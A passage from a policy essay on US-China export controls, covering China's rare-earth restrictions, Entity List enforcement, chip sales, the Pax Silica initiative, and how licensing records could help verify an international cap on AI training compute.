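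A third view is that both sides have reason to accept limits because each can badly hurt the other. Kritik Bakış's *Minerals vs microchips* (2025), an essay published twelve days after No. 61, argues that supply-chain weapons also harm the state that uses them. It recommends narrow, practical steps to keep civilian trade steady and predictable. Such limits could be partly self-enforcing, since a government that broke its promise would face the other's controls again. The paired suspensions of No. 61 and the Affiliates Rule follow this logic.

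Posen and Fishman, who hold the first two views, both want the United States to reduce its dependence on China, but they disagree about what it should do in the meantime. Under the third view, Washington would give up some enforcement in return for a lower risk of retaliation, which is worthwhile only if the limits last.

### What Washington enforced during the truce

American decisions about the Entity List are the best evidence for Posen's view. By June 2026 the United States had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that a government committee had approved new listings that the administration had not published (Malay Mail, 2026). The administration had held back from listing companies including the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks. Two sources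 said it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump in July of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important, but did not explain why the department would hold back companies that a committee had already approved.

The easing of H200 controls is weaker evidence. Fishman presents it as a further American concession after No. 61, but Reuters also points to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Lutnick's wish to make China dependent on American chips may be another reason.

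Some lapses in enforcement had no obvious link to Chinese threats. One began months before No. 61, when the Commerce Department suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the department acknowledged that the suspension had let Chinese companies buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

The United States expanded its export controls in November 2026. It issued the remote access rule and then added seven entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. They included Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and one company tied to Alibaba, according to seldon.report's *24 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Caixin's reporting. China threatened countermeasures against the remote access rule but had announced none by 1 December.

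Washington can therefore still enforce its rules alone, at least against companies in third countries. It has been much more cautious about large companies in China. Acting in Southeast Asia may carry less risk of Chinese retaliation, but it shifts much of the economic cost to that region. seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Banks also withheld about $500 million in credit for a Singapore cloud company's planned deal with ByteDance.

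### How soon buyers could do without Chinese rare earths

A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, according to Fishman. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States can break China's leverage in two years. Fishman's estimate covers only mining, and China's hold is much stronger in refining. A new mine therefore helps little if its ore has to go to China for separation. A refinery that uses ore from an existing mine could open sooner, but it would need equipment and skills that are scarce outside China.

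Two years looks optimistic for dysprosium and terbium, because the largest source of both is clay from Myanmar and China dominates the refining. Nine years is too pessimistic for projects already well advanced. Even on Bessent's estimate, China would keep its leverage long enough to affect more than one generation of AI chips.

A country can weaken the threat by replacing only some of its Chinese supplies. Suppose it uses 100 tonnes of dysprosium a year, of which 20 go into weapons and chipmaking equipment and 80 into cars and appliances. A refinery producing 20 tonnes would meet only a fifth of demand, but it could keep the most sensitive factories open during an embargo. The first tonnes of alternative supply therefore reduce the loss from retaliation more than later ones.

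Such a refinery is hard to keep in business when there is no embargo. Chinese producers can usually undercut it, and its customers have little reason to pay more until they need it. The Trump administration has proposed a critical-minerals trade zone in which allies would set minimum prices, finance projects together and buy from one another on stable terms.

The United States also launched a forum called FORGE in February 2026 to replace the Minerals Security Partnership, an earlier group of allied governments. All 17 members of the old group reportedly agreed to the wider mandate (CSIS, *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*). In July, FORGE set up one working group to find investment for projects and another to coordinate policy (Resources for the Future, *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector*). Because the forum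 was still organising its search for projects five months after its launch, it is unlikely to change the supply of dysprosium by January 2027.

### Whether China still needs American chips

In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House committee on China, called H200 chips "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities. Eight months later, James described Chinese chips as having cornered the Chinese market. Both statements can be true, because Beijing limits imports of American chips and Chinese chips could therefore corner the market without being as good.

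The applications to sell 3.4 million American chips suggest that Chinese companies still want them, although sellers may have asked for more than they expected to deliver. FDD argues that the H200 sales ease the strain on China and give it time to move more fully to its own chips. If so, the sales would not make China dependent on American chips later.

Lutnick's strategy of getting China addicted to American chips also depends on Beijing letting its companies buy them freely. Beijing can instead use import licences to admit enough chips to fill urgent gaps and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

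American leverage over finished chips is therefore less secure than Nvidia's market share suggests. US control over the machines and software used to make and design chips is more lasting, because a protected market alone is not enough for a Chinese chipmaker to catch up. Many of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States needs those countries' cooperation to keep that control.

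### What Pax Silica adds

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

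The commitments in the *Pax Silica Declaration* are weak. It calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security", but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policies. Members do not have to adopt matching export controls, or share dysprosium with a member that China cuts off.

Singapore was one of the declaration's first seven signatories, but that did not protect it from American controls either. Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips there. Washington may have good reasons to worry about diversion through Singapore, but other governments can see that signing the declaration does not exempt their companies.

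Coordination still matters because countries can weaken one another by seeking security separately. Fishman cites research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop". When one country leaves a shared market, the market becomes less valuable to the rest, so others leave too. For example, if five allies each reserved their magnet orders for a domestic plant, every plant might be too small to compete with China's, whereas one or two shared plants might survive.

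### Licences and an international AI agreement

If the United States, China and other countries agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, inspectors would need to know who has large numbers of AI chips. American export licensing records could help, because they show where many advanced chips go and how powerful those chips are. Inspectors could compare these records with the number of chips that a data centre declares.

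Chinese records would be much less useful for this purpose. They could show that a chip plant had bought spare motors and sputtering targets, but not how many AI chips it had made or who received them. China's controls would therefore give it considerable power to block a plant's supplies, but little information about whether anyone was keeping the agreement. China would have reason to demand access to American records, or to insist that both countries give their records to an international body.

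The negotiators would also have to decide who can stop a sale. Suppose each government wrongly refuses 10% of honest buyers and correctly refuses 70% of cheats, and they make their decisions independently:

| Rule | Honest buyers refused | Cheats stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either government can refuse | 19% | 91% |
| Both governments must refuse | 1% | 49% |

Two separate licensing systems produce the first result, which is better for catching cheats. But this assumes that officials refuse sales only because of the AI agreement. If one government also refused sales to gain leverage in a tariff dispute, and so turned away 40% of honest buyers, the two systems together would refuse 46% of honest buyers. Under the second rule, they would refuse only 4%.

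No. 61 would make such misuse easy, because MOFCOM promised only "case-by-case" review for advanced chips and gave no criteria. An AI agreement could list the permitted grounds for refusal, set a firm deadline and guarantee approval for plants that pass inspection. It could also let either government freeze a suspicious sale for, say, 30 days. The sale would then go ahead unless a joint panel confirmed the objection. The drawback is that a government with strong secret evidence would have to share it or let the sale proceed.

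Export controls could also help the United States and China hold each other to the agreement. Washington could stop deliveries of chipmaking equipment if a Chinese company exceeded the cap, and Beijing could stop exports of dysprosium if an American company did. Few other penalties would trouble either country, which is a good argument that mutual vulnerability makes limits possible.

But both governments are trying to become less vulnerable to the other's export controls. If Fishman's policy succeeds, a Chinese embargo will do much less harm to the United States, and Beijing will be less able to punish an American violation of an agreement. Chinese progress on chips would weaken the American penalty in the same way. An agreement that depended on these threats would become less reliable as they weakened, so it would need inspections and other penalties from the start.

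### Countries with neither chokepoint

At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned smaller countries of a world in which "integration becomes the source of your subordination" and urged them to band together. Banding together would help the Malaysian chip plant waiting for its German machine only if the group had something the US or China needed.

Canada has more protection from US economic pressure than its size suggests. It sends over 75% of its exports to the United States, but American refineries, power grids and carmakers also rely on Canadian supplies. Trump exempted most Canadian goods from his 25% tariff, and by December 2025 the average rate they actually faced was 3.1%, according to Fishman. A country can therefore discourage pressure without a near monopoly if cutting it off would also be expensive for the stronger state.

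Bilateral bargaining can help too. In July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the United Arab Emirates, making it easier for the country to buy Nvidia's chips, The Standard reports. Singapore, by contrast, signed Pax Silica in December 2025 and got stricter rules eleven months later. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a government should seek specific licensing terms before it signs a declaration such as Pax Silica.

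Joining Pax Silica, an American group, also puts a country's relations with China at risk. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes the group as a way to counter China's expanding technology industry, so China is unlikely to regard a new signatory as neutral. A country that depends on Chinese magnets might reasonably stay out, especially while the declaration offers no help against retaliation.

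Malaysia could try to take over some of the checking. BIS already exempts certain lithography machines from its strictest threshold if the exporting country has its own control on them. Malaysia could ask for similar treatment of data centres in return for licensing their large customers and inspecting the chips. Its officials would then make most of the decisions, and Washington would learn less about ordinary customers. But China might see the arrangement as Malaysia enforcing an American rule.

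Even with such a deal with Washington, the German machine's positioning unit would need a Chinese licence if No. 61 returned. The Malaysian plant could best protect itself by asking the German company, before ordering, whether it can supply magnets made without Chinese dysprosium or Chinese technology, and by keeping a spare unit in Malaysia.
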